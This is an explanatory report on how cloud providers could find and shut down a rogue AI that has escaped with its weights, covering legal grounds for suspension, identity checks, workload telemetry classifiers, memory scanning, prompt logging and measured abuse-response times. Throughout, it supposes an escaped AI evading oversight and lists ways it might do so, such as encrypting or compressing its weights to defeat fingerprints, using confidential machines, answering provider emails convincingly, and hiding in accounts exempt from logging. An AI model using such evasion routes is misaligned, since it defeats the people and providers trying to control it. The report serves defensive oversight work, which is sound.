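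### Banks and their cloud contracts

Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU have additional protection under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Their contracts with cloud companies must set notice periods for termination and give the firms a way to recover their data when the contract ends. If the cloud service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also require the provider to keep the service running for a transition period while the firm moves elsewhere.

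These rules could delay the end of a bank's cloud contract by months. They don't expressly forbid an emergency suspension, and DORA also requires the provider to help the bank when an incident affects the service. If an AI broke into a bank's account, the provider could stop the affected machines while working with the bank to keep its payments running. A total suspension would be much harder to reconcile with a duty to keep critical services available, so the provider would probably want the bank's agreement first.

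### What a provider may tell others

Stopping a workload discloses nothing about the customer, so privacy law rarely prevents a suspension. It matters when the provider wants to warn someone else. The main US statute, the Stored Communications Act, bans unauthorised access to stored communications but exempts access authorised by the provider of the service. Whether AWS may open a customer's files therefore depends more on AWS's own promises than on this ban.

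The act is stricter about sharing the files. It generally forbids companies that offer storage or computing to the public from disclosing the contents of their customers' communications to anyone. But according to FindLaw's copy of the statute, a provider may give records about a customer, such as a name, payment details or login addresses, to anyone except a government body, which can get them only under an exception or with a legal demand such as a warrant.

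Suppose AWS stops a workload that it believes is a model stolen from an AI developer. Under this act, AWS could tell the developer which account was running it and give Google the login addresses, because neither company is a government body. AWS's own contract and other privacy laws might still restrict this. AWS probably couldn't send either company a copy of the customer's files. The developer could instead send a digital fingerprint of the stolen weights for AWS to check against the files on the machine.

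Three exceptions would be useful in an emergency:

- A provider may disclose both contents and records to a government body if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that the danger requires disclosure without delay.
- It may disclose them to anyone as far as this is necessary to provide its service or to protect its own rights or property.
- It may disclose them with the customer's consent, which an honest business with an intruder in its account would have good reason to give.

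The first exception would cover an AI that was shutting down hospital equipment, but not one that was only emptying cryptocurrency wallets, however much it stole. This exception allows disclosure only to a government body, so AWS could send the files to the FBI but would need another basis for sending them to the developer best able to recognise the model. The second exception is not limited to government recipients, but it protects the provider's own property, not that of the AI's victims.

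Another US law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, fills part of this gap. It protects companies from lawsuits when they follow its rules for sharing technical signs of an attack with each other or with the government. These signs can include malicious addresses and samples of harmful code. A stopgap measure keeps the protections in force only until 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them to 2035. Renewal has stalled in the Senate because Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants any long-term extension to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

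If the protections lapsed, providers could still suspend customers and use the exceptions in the older law. But their lawyers would have more reason to hesitate before letting them warn a competitor, even though a rogue AI that had lost its account with one provider might already be renting another machine from that competitor.

### Proposals to make providers check identities

Know-your-customer rules, which banks have followed for decades, require a company to verify who its customers are. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government extend such rules to companies that rent out computing for advanced AI. At the time, US cloud providers had no duty to verify customers' identities before giving them access to the most powerful chips.

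Under Egan and Heim's scheme, providers would check customers who used more than a set amount of computing, counted in total operations. Providers can estimate this from the chip-hours they already bill for. They would also keep records, look for fraud, and report customers who matched high-risk profiles supplied by the government. The government could require them to deny access to particular customers. Egan and Heim argued that cloud access is easier to control than exported chips because a provider can restrict it or cut it off at any stage.

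The paper also discusses rogue AI, though only in a footnote. It describes a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks extra computing to copy itself, and it calls for checks that anyone renting computing is a legitimate legal entity. But the paper's threshold is designed to catch the training of frontier models, and the computing needed to run models in large deployments is outside its scope. An escaped AI that rented eight chips to run a finished model could stay far below the threshold.

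The US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule on 29 January 2024. It would require US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers and report certain large AI training projects, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, means rented computing. Under the proposal, the Commerce Secretary could also impose prohibitions or conditions on customers from particular countries.

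The identity checks go back to an executive order of 19 January 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, describes the order as a response to malicious cyber actors' use of rented infrastructure. The government complained that foreign attackers had used American cloud services to steal data, spy and target critical infrastructure (Friedman, 2024, *Commerce Dept. proposes rule establishing parameters to verify foreign customers*).

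The proposal defined rented infrastructure broadly, including proxy services, which pass on internet traffic for others, and services that translate website names into numerical addresses. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* also describes internal and outside audits, government approval of each provider's identification programme, and civil and criminal penalties. But the rule is still a proposal, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. Even if it took effect, its focus on foreigners would leave a gap, because an AI with a stolen American identity might pass as a domestic customer.

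### What an identity check would add

A provider can suspend an attacking workload without knowing who is behind it. Identity checks would help more when a suspended customer tries to return. Without them, a customer suspended on Monday can come back on Tuesday with a new email address and a different payment card. A provider that had verified a passport or company registration could recognise the customer and refuse. It could also find other accounts under the same identity and suspend them together.

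Identity checks would make it harder for a banned AI to return, because it has no legal identity of its own. It would have to steal an identity or persuade a person to lend one, and do so again after each ban. That is harder than creating an email address, though criminals already trade in stolen documents. An AI that took over an honest customer's account could avoid the check, because the owner would already have passed it.

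A ban would also have to remain in force when the AI moves from one company to another. The Stored Communications Act would let US providers exchange customer records for this purpose, but an agreement among competitors to refuse the same customers could lead to an antitrust claim like Parler's. Egan and Heim recommended that the government publish guidance on how providers could share information without breaking antitrust law.

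Identity checks could even slow a suspension down. CloudPundit's *Are B2B cloud service agreements safe?*, by an analyst who once ran an internet provider's abuse department, reports that providers do little or no verification of customers who accept the standard terms with a click, and may assume the worst and cut them off immediately. Providers vet large customers with negotiated contracts more thoroughly, so they tend to assume that a violation is an accident and often exempt these customers from automated enforcement. A passport check alone wouldn't earn that much trust. But an AI renting through a real company with a good payment history might get a warning and an offer of help in a case where the provider would take an anonymous account offline.

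## What evidence does a provider have about a customer's workload?

Providers know a lot about how a customer's machines behave but little about the programs running on them. A provider can learn that a rented machine is attacking a hospital, that its chips are busy day and night, or that the customer paid with a stolen card. It normally can't read the customer's code or data, and on some machines it has no technical means of doing so.

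To identify a rogue AI, a provider would have to establish that the workload is doing harm, that an AI is running it, and that no person directs the AI. To suspend the workload, the provider normally needs only evidence of harm, because the security ground in AWS's agreement depends on the risk that a customer's use creates, not on who or what is behind it. Evidence of harm is also the easiest to get, because victims can supply it.

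### Abuse reports

A useful abuse report consists mostly of technical details. For an attempted break-in, AWS asks for the date, time and time zone, the addresses of the attacking and targeted machines, the ports (numbered channels) they used, and log extracts showing the intensity and duration of the activity. Google Cloud's form has fields for the addresses, the logs and the headers sent with a web request.

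The time given in an abuse report matters because cloud addresses pass from one customer to another. If a victim gives the wrong time zone, the provider could mistakenly identify the customer who rented the address eight hours later. AWS invites customers to reply to an abuse notice if they think AWS has identified the wrong account.

An abuse report with good logs is strong evidence of harm, but a provider receives one only if somebody notices the attack, works out which provider the IP address belongs to, and reports it. The report also reveals little about the attacker. For example, an AI guessing passwords on a hospital's login page may look exactly like a twenty-line script doing the same.

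AWS's notice to the customer includes the report AWS received, sometimes with the log extracts. An honest business needs this information to find the problem, but a rogue AI reading the account's email could use it to stop only the reported activities and continue its others.

### Network traffic and sign-up data

All traffic to and from a rented machine passes through the provider's network, so the provider can record which addresses the machine contacts, when, and how much data it sends. This is enough to spot a machine that tries to connect to thousands of strangers' computers in an hour. Encryption hides the contents of most connections but not their destinations. If an AI agent relies on a hosted model, the provider would see encrypted messages going to an AI company, as it would for any business with a chatbot on its website.

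Providers also collect data when a customer signs up. Heim and colleagues, who reviewed the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed some of them, list names, billing addresses, card details, IP addresses, device identifiers and language settings among the data that providers hold. A provider can be much surer of what a customer has rented than of who the customer is. Customers can fake much of this information, but they would find it very hard or impossible to alter the billing records of which hardware they rented and for how long, because the provider creates those records.

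Payment data is most useful for detecting fraud. If a bank reports that a customer's card is stolen, the provider has a reason to suspend the account without inspecting its machines. But people have long used stolen cards, so the report hardly raises the chance that the customer is an AI.

### Leaked keys and unusual activity

Google warns customers when it finds that they may have published their credentials in a public code repository or on a website. The alert means that a stranger could enter the account, but it doesn't show that anyone has. Some of the keys may be public on purpose, so Google Cloud tells those customers to check their activity and bills and to restrict what the key can do. A search of public websites also can't find a key that an intruder copied from an engineer's laptop. The provider would have to detect that theft from how the intruder used the key.

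Google Cloud says it uses algorithms to detect unusual use, based on the types of resources that most legitimate customers use, the customer's own history, and the behaviour of known malicious projects. Suppose an accounting firm has rented the same two machines for three years and then starts forty GPU machines at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The firm's history makes the change suspicious, even if the new machines never connect to any outside system.

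A new account has no past activity for the provider to compare with its current use. If a rogue AI opened an account and added a machine every few weeks, it would look like a small, growing company. Google says its algorithms mistake a customer's intentional behaviour for malice only in "extremely rare instances", but it gives no figure.

Unusual activity is often cryptocurrency mining, in which a computer earns digital money by doing huge numbers of calculations. Intruders like it because they keep the money while the account's owner pays for the computing. Google Cloud's terms forbid mining without written approval, and Google has built a scanner to detect it inside customers' machines.

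### Scanning a machine's memory

Google's Virtual Machine Threat Detection scanner runs in the hypervisor, the software that creates virtual machines and shares a physical server among them. The hypervisor runs beneath the customer's operating system, so Google can read a virtual machine's memory without installing anything inside it, and malware in the machine has trouble interfering with the scan.

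Google Cloud scans the memory of each covered machine just after the customer creates it and then every 30 minutes. The scanner calculates hashes (short fingerprints of data) from the contents of memory and compares them with those of known cryptocurrency mining programs. It also searches for patterns that suggest mining, such as particular numbers used in mining calculations. At least once a day, Google Cloud copies the machine's disks and checks the copies for known malware.

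Google had good reason to start with cryptocurrency mining when it launched VM Threat Detection. Peacock's launch post, *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*, cites a Google report in which 86% of compromised cloud machines were mining cryptocurrency.

The service does more to protect customers from intruders than to stop customers from harming others. Google enables it automatically for organisations that subscribe to the premium tier of its security product, shows them the findings, and lets them turn it off. Google doesn't say in its documentation that a finding leads to suspension. The scanner might detect a rogue AI in a subscriber's account, but an AI that had opened its own account would have no reason to subscribe.

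The same technique could in principle search customers' disks for an escaped model, using a fingerprint of the weights supplied by the developer. But an exact fingerprint matches only an exact copy, so an AI could defeat it by encrypting the file or by storing the weights in a more compact number format, as people routinely do to make models cheaper to run. Google describes scanning only the virtual machine's memory and disks, while a running model's weights sit mostly in the GPU's own memory.

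### Machines that the provider can't look inside

AWS, by contrast, has removed its own access to customer data. Its Nitro System, the hardware and software underneath its virtual machines, has no mechanism for any person or system to log in to the server, read a virtual machine's memory, or open its encrypted disks. According to AWS, staff maintain the servers through a limited set of logged commands, none of which can access customer data. This makes subtle faults harder to diagnose, because engineers can't examine them on the live machine and must ask the customer to help reproduce them on separate hardware.

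Slides from AWS (2026) extend the claim to AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. So whether AWS's contracts let it inspect a suspected AI makes little difference while the AI is running, because AWS would have no way to read the AI's memory and couldn't add one quickly in an emergency.

Other machines get similar protection from encryption. Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk and messages on a network, but a program usually has to decrypt its data in memory before using it, and the hypervisor can read that memory. Confidential computing uses hardware to hide a running program from the machine's owner, usually by keeping the memory encrypted so that only the processor can decrypt it. MITRE's *MID-024*, an entry in a catalogue of security measures, describes this as a way to keep data confidential even if the hypervisor is untrustworthy.

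Google's scanner can't examine Confidential VMs, Google's name for virtual machines with encrypted memory. It also can't scan disks that customers have encrypted with keys they manage. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want both, so a provider can't treat the choice as suspicious. According to AWS, every Nitro-based machine has this protection by default, and customers don't need to change their code.

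Even with confidential computing, the provider can see the customer's bill, the addresses the machine contacts, and the electricity it uses. It can also turn the machine off. If a hospital's logs show an attack coming from a confidential machine, the provider can suspend that machine without knowing what it was running.

Heim and colleagues think the same hardware could eventually let customers prove facts about a workload without revealing it. For instance, a customer might keep its data secret but still prove that a machine was running an approved model. Such proofs would help a provider only if the provider required them, since a rogue AI wouldn't volunteer one.

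### Prompts sent to hosted models

A company that hosts a model can read much more of a customer's workload than one that only rents out machines, because each request arrives as text that the model has to process. Google keeps different amounts of this text for different models, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

| Models | What Google logs | How long | Main exemption |
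|---|---|---|---|
| Most Google models | Prompts, if an automated classifier flags suspicious activity | Up to 90 days | Customers with a negotiated master agreement, by default |
| "Google Frontier Models", currently one version of Gemini 4 | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days, inside the customer's own environment | Master-agreement customers are exempt from human review by default |
| Other companies' "Advanced AI", including Claude Fable, Claude Mythos and GPT Astra | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Projects that the model's developer has approved for zero data retention |

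For the "Advanced AI" group, Google and the model's developer both use automated tools to check the logs. Customers who use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 through Google must also share their data with Anthropic, the models' developer. If a log looks suspicious, Google's staff may ask the customer for an explanation, and Google may suspend a customer that doesn't address the problem or whose abuse is severe or repeated. A rogue AI that controlled the account's email could presumably write a convincing explanation.

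Logged prompts are the best evidence a provider is likely to get that an AI is acting without human direction. An agent's requests often include its plans and the results of its earlier actions, so the logs could show it planning to hide from its developer. That would be much more specific evidence than a traffic record. A lack of human messages would be weak evidence, because ordinary agents may work for hours on one instruction. Exemptions from logging also matter, because a large company that has negotiated one would be an attractive place for an AI to hide.

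An AI running on its own copy of its weights would leave no such log.

### Recognising an AI from outside the program

A GPU's power draw and memory use vary with the work it does. Researchers have used these measurements to distinguish AI training from inference (running a trained model) and from work unrelated to AI. Most of these researchers want to enforce rules on training, but a provider could use the same methods to find out whether a customer is running an AI at all.

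In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took one reading per second from nine counters built into Nvidia's chips, including power draw, temperature and memory use. None of the counters reveals a customer's code or data. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, totaling about 117 hours of GPU time, with workloads ranging from training image classifiers to running chatbots, mining cryptocurrency and rendering video. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to distinguish training from other workloads.

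The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It identified 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other runs as training. About 62% of the runs were training, a far larger share of positive cases than a detector of rare events would have in practice.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to fool their own classifier over five rounds, using 20 families of tricks such as slowing the chip down or mixing a little training into a lot of inference. They retrained it on the new tricks after each round. It averaged 95.2% against families it had not been trained on, or 92.2% when they included attackers who had studied its inner workings. Its worst result was 43%, against an attacker who had studied its inner workings, adjusted only a small set of added weights, and hid the updates among ordinary inference.

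Training is hard to disguise because it uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same text. After a model processes the text, training requires a second pass to work out how to adjust the weights, which takes about twice as much computation as the first. An evader can spread the energy use over a longer time but can't avoid it.

These counters are trustworthy only if nobody tampers with them. A customer who rents a virtual machine usually doesn't control the underlying server, but *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that today's GPUs offer little trustworthy telemetry when the server's operator is also a suspect. It proposes running test calculations on the chip and using their timing to judge how busy the chip is.

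Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured electrical current instead of using the chip's own counters. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made five-second recordings at ten million measurements per second. The 930 recordings covered 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier sorted them into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

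Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed training by 28% to 69% in the cases they measured. They tested a classifier on each disguise after it had seen the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises, and between 48% and 88% for the hardest. Adding a rule that looks for the brief dip in power when a model updates its weights raised detection for the hardest disguise to at least 98%.

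Accuracy in the high nineties may still not be enough. In 2024, Heim and colleagues cited classifiers that were 95% accurate on a different task, distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures, and warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high for real use. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues judged that there were no technological hurdles to data-centre-level monitoring, in which they include classifying workloads by external measurements. They gave software monitoring their lowest readiness grade, meaning it lacks even working prototypes, and noted that it may be easier to subvert than other methods.

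These classifiers have a more basic limitation for finding a rogue AI, because an AI that has escaped with its weights would spend most of its time on inference, and every company that runs its own chatbot also runs inference. Neither study tested whether classifiers can separate harmful inference from harmless inference, or an escaped agent from one that a person supervises. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference runs also only read input text and generated none, so their results don't cover an agent writing out its plans word by word.

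*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) expects training and inference to become harder to tell apart if their computing patterns converge. If an agent uses a hosted model for its thinking, the machine it rents needs no GPU, so these classifiers would have nothing to measure.

The classifiers would be more useful for checking what customers say they are running. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could ask large customers to declare their workloads and then test those declarations. If a customer said it was rendering a film but its chips were clearly running a language model, the provider would have good reason to ask questions, whoever was behind the account.

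### A quiet AI leaves little to act on

In the earlier example, an AI translates documents, pays its bills and attacks nobody. Its provider would have the same records for it as for a two-person translation company: a working email address, a clean payment history, encrypted traffic to a few dozen clients, and perhaps a GPU running inference all day.

A provider might suspect that no person is in charge of an account if the customer replies to every email within seconds or never answers the phone. But plenty of real businesses avoid the phone and use AI to answer their email. The most convincing evidence would probably come from outside, such as a developer's warning that a model had escaped, along with an address it had contacted or a fingerprint of its weights. Without such a warning, the provider would have to check all its customers, hardly any of whom would be escaped models.

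### Why a very accurate detector would mostly be wrong

If rogue AIs control very few accounts, even an accurate detector used in that search will flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose a provider has one million accounts and rogue AIs control ten of them. Its detector catches 99% of rogue AIs and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless accounts, a much lower error rate than Rahman and Tajdari's. It would still flag about 1,000 harmless accounts, along with about ten controlled by rogue AIs.

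Suppose ten of a provider's million accounts are rogue, and a detector catches nearly all of them but also flags 0.1% of harmless accounts. It would flag about ten rogue accounts and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its flags would be right. The detector is very good, but most of its flags are wrong because harmless accounts outnumber rogue ones by about 100,000 to one.

With a false positive rate of 3.06%, the provider would have about 30,600 false alarms, or roughly 3,000 for each rogue AI. This is only a rough guide, because Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is designed to detect training, not rogue AIs. A monitor that classified each chip's workload every 30 seconds would also produce 2,880 results per chip per day, each of which could be wrong.

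A thousand flags could still be useful, because staff could review them and ask some of the customers for an explanation. Suspending all of them automatically would interrupt about a hundred innocent workloads for every rogue AI stopped. That might be justified if the AI was about to attack a power grid, but it would be badly out of proportion if the AI was translating manuals.

A second signal can greatly change the numbers. Suppose it catches 90% of rogue AIs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless accounts, and the provider acts only when both signals agree.

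| Evidence required (invented figures) | Rogue accounts flagged | Harmless accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first detector alone | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Both, if their mistakes are independent | 8.9 | 10 | 47% |
| Both, if the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 8.9 | 500 | Under 2% |

The second signal is ten times as likely as the first to flag a harmless account, yet when both flag the same account, they would be right nearly half the time. This holds only if the two signals are wrong about different accounts. Power draw and chip temperature would be a poor pair, because an honest AI company that runs its GPUs hard would trip both. Power draw and a hospital's login records would be a much better pair, because a busy GPU doesn't cause failed logins at a hospital.

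A provider's flags are also more likely to be right if it looks for harm instead of rogue AIs. If 1,000 of the million accounts were attacking other computers, a detector with the original error rates would catch 990 of them and raise about the same number of false alarms, so about half its flags would be right even before anyone checked a second signal. A rogue AI that joined in the attacks would probably be among those 990, and the provider could suspend it without learning that it was an AI.

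## How fast do providers act against abuse today?

Providers can act within minutes when software detects a simple sign of trouble, such as an access key posted on a public website. They usually take hours or days when a person has to read a complaint or the customer gets a chance to fix the problem first. The fastest measures are also the mildest. For example, AWS has restricted a leaked key in about a minute, but that restriction leaves every machine in the account running.

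### Five stages, and a clock for each

A response to abuse has five stages: the harm begins, somebody notices it, the provider learns of it, the provider decides what to do, and the cut-off takes effect. Most response times cover only one or two of these. For example, a rented machine might start guessing a hospital's passwords at midnight. The hospital notices at 8 a.m. and complains to the provider at 10, and the provider suspends the machine at noon. The provider can truthfully report a response time of two hours, even though the attack lasted twelve.

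The last stage is usually short but not instant. A new restriction on a key takes a moment to spread through AWS's systems, and closing an account can take hours.

For a rogue AI, the most important time is how long it needs to copy itself elsewhere. A model whose weights fill one terabyte would take about 13 minutes to copy at ten gigabits per second. Many connections are slower, and the AI would also need a machine to copy itself to. Even so, a provider that takes a day to act might stop only one of several copies.

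### Leaked keys

The most precise measurement of automated enforcement comes from Hercz, in *What happens when you leak AWS credentials*. Hercz, a cloud consultant, created a user with almost no permissions in an AWS account and deliberately published its key on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. The test took place in March 2023, so it is history, but it timed nearly every stage:

| Time since the leak | What happened |
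|---|---|
| 67 seconds | AWS attached its quarantine policy to the user |
| 80 seconds | A stranger's software began using the key to look around the account |
| 116 seconds | AWS's warning email arrived |

AWS applied its quarantine policy 13 seconds before the stranger acted, but the stranger's commands still reached the account. Hercz attributes this to the short delay before a new policy takes effect. However, the policy also left many read-only commands unblocked, including at least one that the stranger tried. That command failed only because Hercz had given the key so few permissions.

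One test can't establish a typical time, and this one used a site that AWS watches closely. Hercz suspects that GitHub finds the keys and reports them to AWS. AWS says that it monitors multiple sources and acts "swiftly", but gives no times.

Keys leaked elsewhere can stay public for much longer. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) looked for working credentials in nine snapshots of a large archive of websites and found that they stayed public for 12 months on average. The number of active credentials fell by only 10% in the first month. Keys for clouds such as AWS and Azure disappeared sooner than most. The study covers many services besides clouds, and nine snapshots are too few to reveal a response measured in minutes. Still, it suggests that quick detection depends a lot on where the key appears.

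### Quarantine is fast, but owners are slow

AWS leaves a quarantined key active to avoid disrupting the customer's production systems. It opens a support case and, Techzine reports, holds the customer responsible for replacing the key.

Many customers do not disable their leaked keys. On 10 August 2026, the security company Truffle Security retested 10,616 AWS keys that had leaked in the previous four years and had worked when it first found them. *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* reports that 88% still worked. The company then tried to list the policies attached to the 7,590 working keys that belonged to users other than an account's all-powerful root user. It found AWS's quarantine policy on 929 of them. Of these, 112 carried a version of the policy that AWS stopped applying in 2023, so AWS had flagged them at least three years earlier.

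AWS had quarantined at least 12% of the leaked keys, and the true share could be far higher, because Truffle Security could read the policies of only 1,157 users. Truffle Security warns that it was more likely to be able to read the policies of quarantined users. The sample also leaves out every key that its owner deleted before Truffle Security's scanners found it. The study is good evidence that quarantined keys can survive for years, but it can't be used to measure how often AWS misses a leak or how quickly it reacts.

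Leaked root keys are a bigger problem because nobody can narrow what a root key is allowed to do. AWS's quarantine works by restricting a user, so it can't contain a root key in the same way. The owner has to delete the key, or AWS has to take some broader action against the account. Root keys made up about one in six of the 64,024 keys in Truffle Security's whole collection.

Even an ordinary key remains useful under quarantine. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* summarises an analysis by Corey Quinn, a cloud economist, who read the published policy and listed what it still permits. An intruder could run commands on machines that are already on, stop the account's activity log, delete the audit trail, and take on other roles in the account. Taking on other roles matters most for a rogue AI, because the quarantined key can't start new machines but might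 be able to switch to a role that can. Whether it could would depend on how the customer had set up the account, and Quinn did not demonstrate an attack.

AWS has also extended the policy as attackers found new uses for stolen keys. The policy now covers Bedrock, which the version Hercz published in 2023 did not mention.

Customers can go further than AWS does when a key leaks. The UK's Ministry of Justice has set up its AWS accounts so that when AWS reports an exposed key, a program disables the key, attaches a quarantine policy and alerts the staff on duty. The ministry says this finishes within seconds of AWS detecting the leak. An honest organisation can therefore have a leaked key disabled almost immediately, if it has decided in advance to accept the disruption.

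### Mining detection

Cryptocurrency mining is a good test of how fast providers react to a program that is already running. Miners hurry because they earn money only until someone stops them. SC Magazine's *Vast majority of compromised Google Cloud Platform instances executed by cryptominers* reports that in 2021 Google examined 50 compromised machines on its cloud and found that the mining software arrived within 22 seconds of the break-in in 58% of cases. Google concluded that scripts had done this without human help.

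AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* describes a larger, more recent campaign, in which intruders began using stolen AWS credentials on 2 November 2025. They first checked how many machines each account could rent, using a test mode that confirms permissions without starting anything. Their miners were running within ten minutes of their first access. They created 14 groups of machines, each set to start with 20 machines and grow to as many as 999, and in some attacks also set up more than 50 clusters for running packaged programs. When the groups had used up their quotas, the intruders rented more machines directly.

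The attackers also slowed the clean-up by turning on a setting that protects machines from accidental deletion. The victim had to turn it off before deleting an affected machine, and the setting could make automated clean-up tools fail.

AWS noticed the campaign because the same methods appeared in several customers' accounts. It says it alerted them "quickly" but doesn't say how long that took, so its response time can't be compared with the attackers' measured ten minutes. The post describes the clean-up as the customers' job and doesn't mention AWS suspending anyone.

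Google's memory scanner runs every 30 minutes, so a miner that starts at a random moment between two scans will run for about 15 minutes on average before the next one. This is a rough estimate of how quickly a provider could notice a miner, before the provider acts, and it applies only to customers who have the scanner. For the rest of its cloud, Google infers mining from signs such as unusual processor use and the rapid creation of machines.

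Google usually responds to suspected abuse with measures milder than suspension. According to *Google Cloud outlines targeted response to cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026), it first slows or limits the traffic linked to suspected mining or AI misuse while the customer's legitimate work continues. It can also restrict a compromised user. Google treats suspending a project as a last resort, for cases that put the platform or the customer's finances at serious risk.

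Throttling suits a bank with one infected machine. But this automatic first response could come long before a suspension, and a rogue AI might take the slowdown as a warning.

### When the customer gets a warning first

The 24-hour warning in Google's contract limits how early Google may act, but the contract doesn't require Google to act once the time is up. Mitchell's account suggests that Google often prefers a narrower response.

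AWS can also act more slowly than its contract allows. In 2021, it could have suspended Parler immediately but gave at least a day's notice. Parler was a prominent customer and the case is old, so it would be a poor guide to how AWS treats a new account opened with a stolen card.

Leaked keys give more recent evidence. In the email that Hercz received, AWS asked for a reply to its support case, partly to "prevent suspension". Yet Truffle Security found 112 keys that still worked in August 2026, though AWS had flagged them at least three years earlier. The most likely explanation is that AWS often doesn't carry out the threat when a leak has caused no visible damage. The typical account in the study spent three cents in July, so AWS had little to worry about. AWS may also have sent those owners a different email, or suspended some of the accounts and later restored them.

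All these delays involve honest customers, or at least customers with a known business. The provider expects them to cooperate, and suspending them would add an outage to the harm the intruder had already done. An analyst who once ran an abuse department reports that providers are much less patient with anonymous customers on standard terms. This report has no comparable timings for the two groups, which matters because a rogue AI could be in either.

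### Complaints from outsiders

European law should eventually make this route easier to measure. The Digital Services Act requires hosts to report each year how many notices of illegal content they received and the median time they took to act on them.

A median response time can hide the cases that matter most here. If a host uses a script to remove 900 phishing pages in an hour each but takes four days to handle each of 100 break-in complaints, its median is one hour. The measurement also starts when the notice arrives, so it excludes the time victims needed to discover the attack and find the right host. Complaints about illegal content also differ somewhat from complaints about a machine attacking other machines.

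Independent researchers have measured more of the process, mainly for phishing, where a fake login page collects people's passwords. In the classic but now dated study, *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing* (2007), Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton tracked reported phishing sites until they disappeared. Ordinary sites had a median lifetime of about 20 hours and a mean of about 62, because a minority lasted much longer. The domains of one well-organised gang lasted about 95 hours on average. The gang spread its pages over many hacked machines, so removing one did little.

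That gang is a better model for a rogue AI than an ordinary phishing site is. A host could promptly remove its own machine and barely affect the gang's operation, because the remaining machines were on somebody else's network.

Phishing attacks can also run for hours before anyone complains. Adam Oest and colleagues, in *Sunrise to Sunset* (2020), reconstructed a year of attacks from 4.8 million visits by victims. On average, an attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last, and anti-phishing organisations detected it about nine hours in. Browser warnings took about another seven hours to reach their full effect. The study didn't measure hosts' decisions, so its times can't simply be added to Moore and Clayton's. But a host that relied on those organisations for its complaints would have learned of the average attack when it was more than a third over.

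Malware has tended to stay online for longer. The Swiss project abuse.ch, which collects reports of websites that distribute malware and passes them to the hosts, said in January 2019 that these sites had stayed active for more than eight days on average. Its volunteers had helped take down about 100,000 of them in ten months. A few hosts that ignore every complaint can raise such an average, so reputable providers may have been much faster.

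These studies are between six and nineteen years old, and hosts have automated a lot since then. They also concern web pages, which anyone can visit to check a complaint. Checking a complaint about an AI agent would be harder, because an outsider sees only its traffic.

### Bans by AI companies

The best-known bans from a hosted model came in response to an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, notified victims and worked with the authorities.

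Anthropic therefore took ten days to map the campaign. It may have imposed the first bans much sooner and the last ones near the end. It is unclear how long the group had been at work before Anthropic noticed, and that first stage could easily be the longest.

The case also shows why a careful company might take several days to decide on a ban that its software could carry out in a second. Banning the first suspicious account before finding the others could alert the attackers and give them time to change their methods, but waiting would leave the victims exposed. Anthropic chose to ban accounts one after another, which cut off each one early but alerted the group.

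Anthropic needed more than a week to find all the group's accounts, even though it could read the group's prompts. A provider that had to reconstruct a similar campaign from network traffic would probably take longer, although it could suspend the first account just as quickly.

### Stolen access to AI models

Thieves now use stolen keys to run expensive AI models, and the keys' owners get the bill. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes cases that Google's incident responders at Mandiant investigated. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in individual incidents, and reached $1 million at some organisations before someone revoked the thieves' access.

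The fastest loss came from a thief who supplied keys to Jet Night, an underground service that resells access to AI models for about $60 a month. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the thief made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. That is at least 17 calls a second and more than $2,000 a minute. At that rate, waiting out a 24-hour warning period would have cost the victim another $3 million, unless a quota or spending limit stopped the calls first.

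It is also unclear how much the providers did to stop these thefts. Jet Night announced several outages to its subscribers, which Google's researchers think probably happened because victims discovered the theft and revoked their own keys. If so, it was again the customers who stopped the abuse. Google may suspend a project when the customer's finances are at serious risk, but Markovic mentions no case in which a provider cut off the access first.

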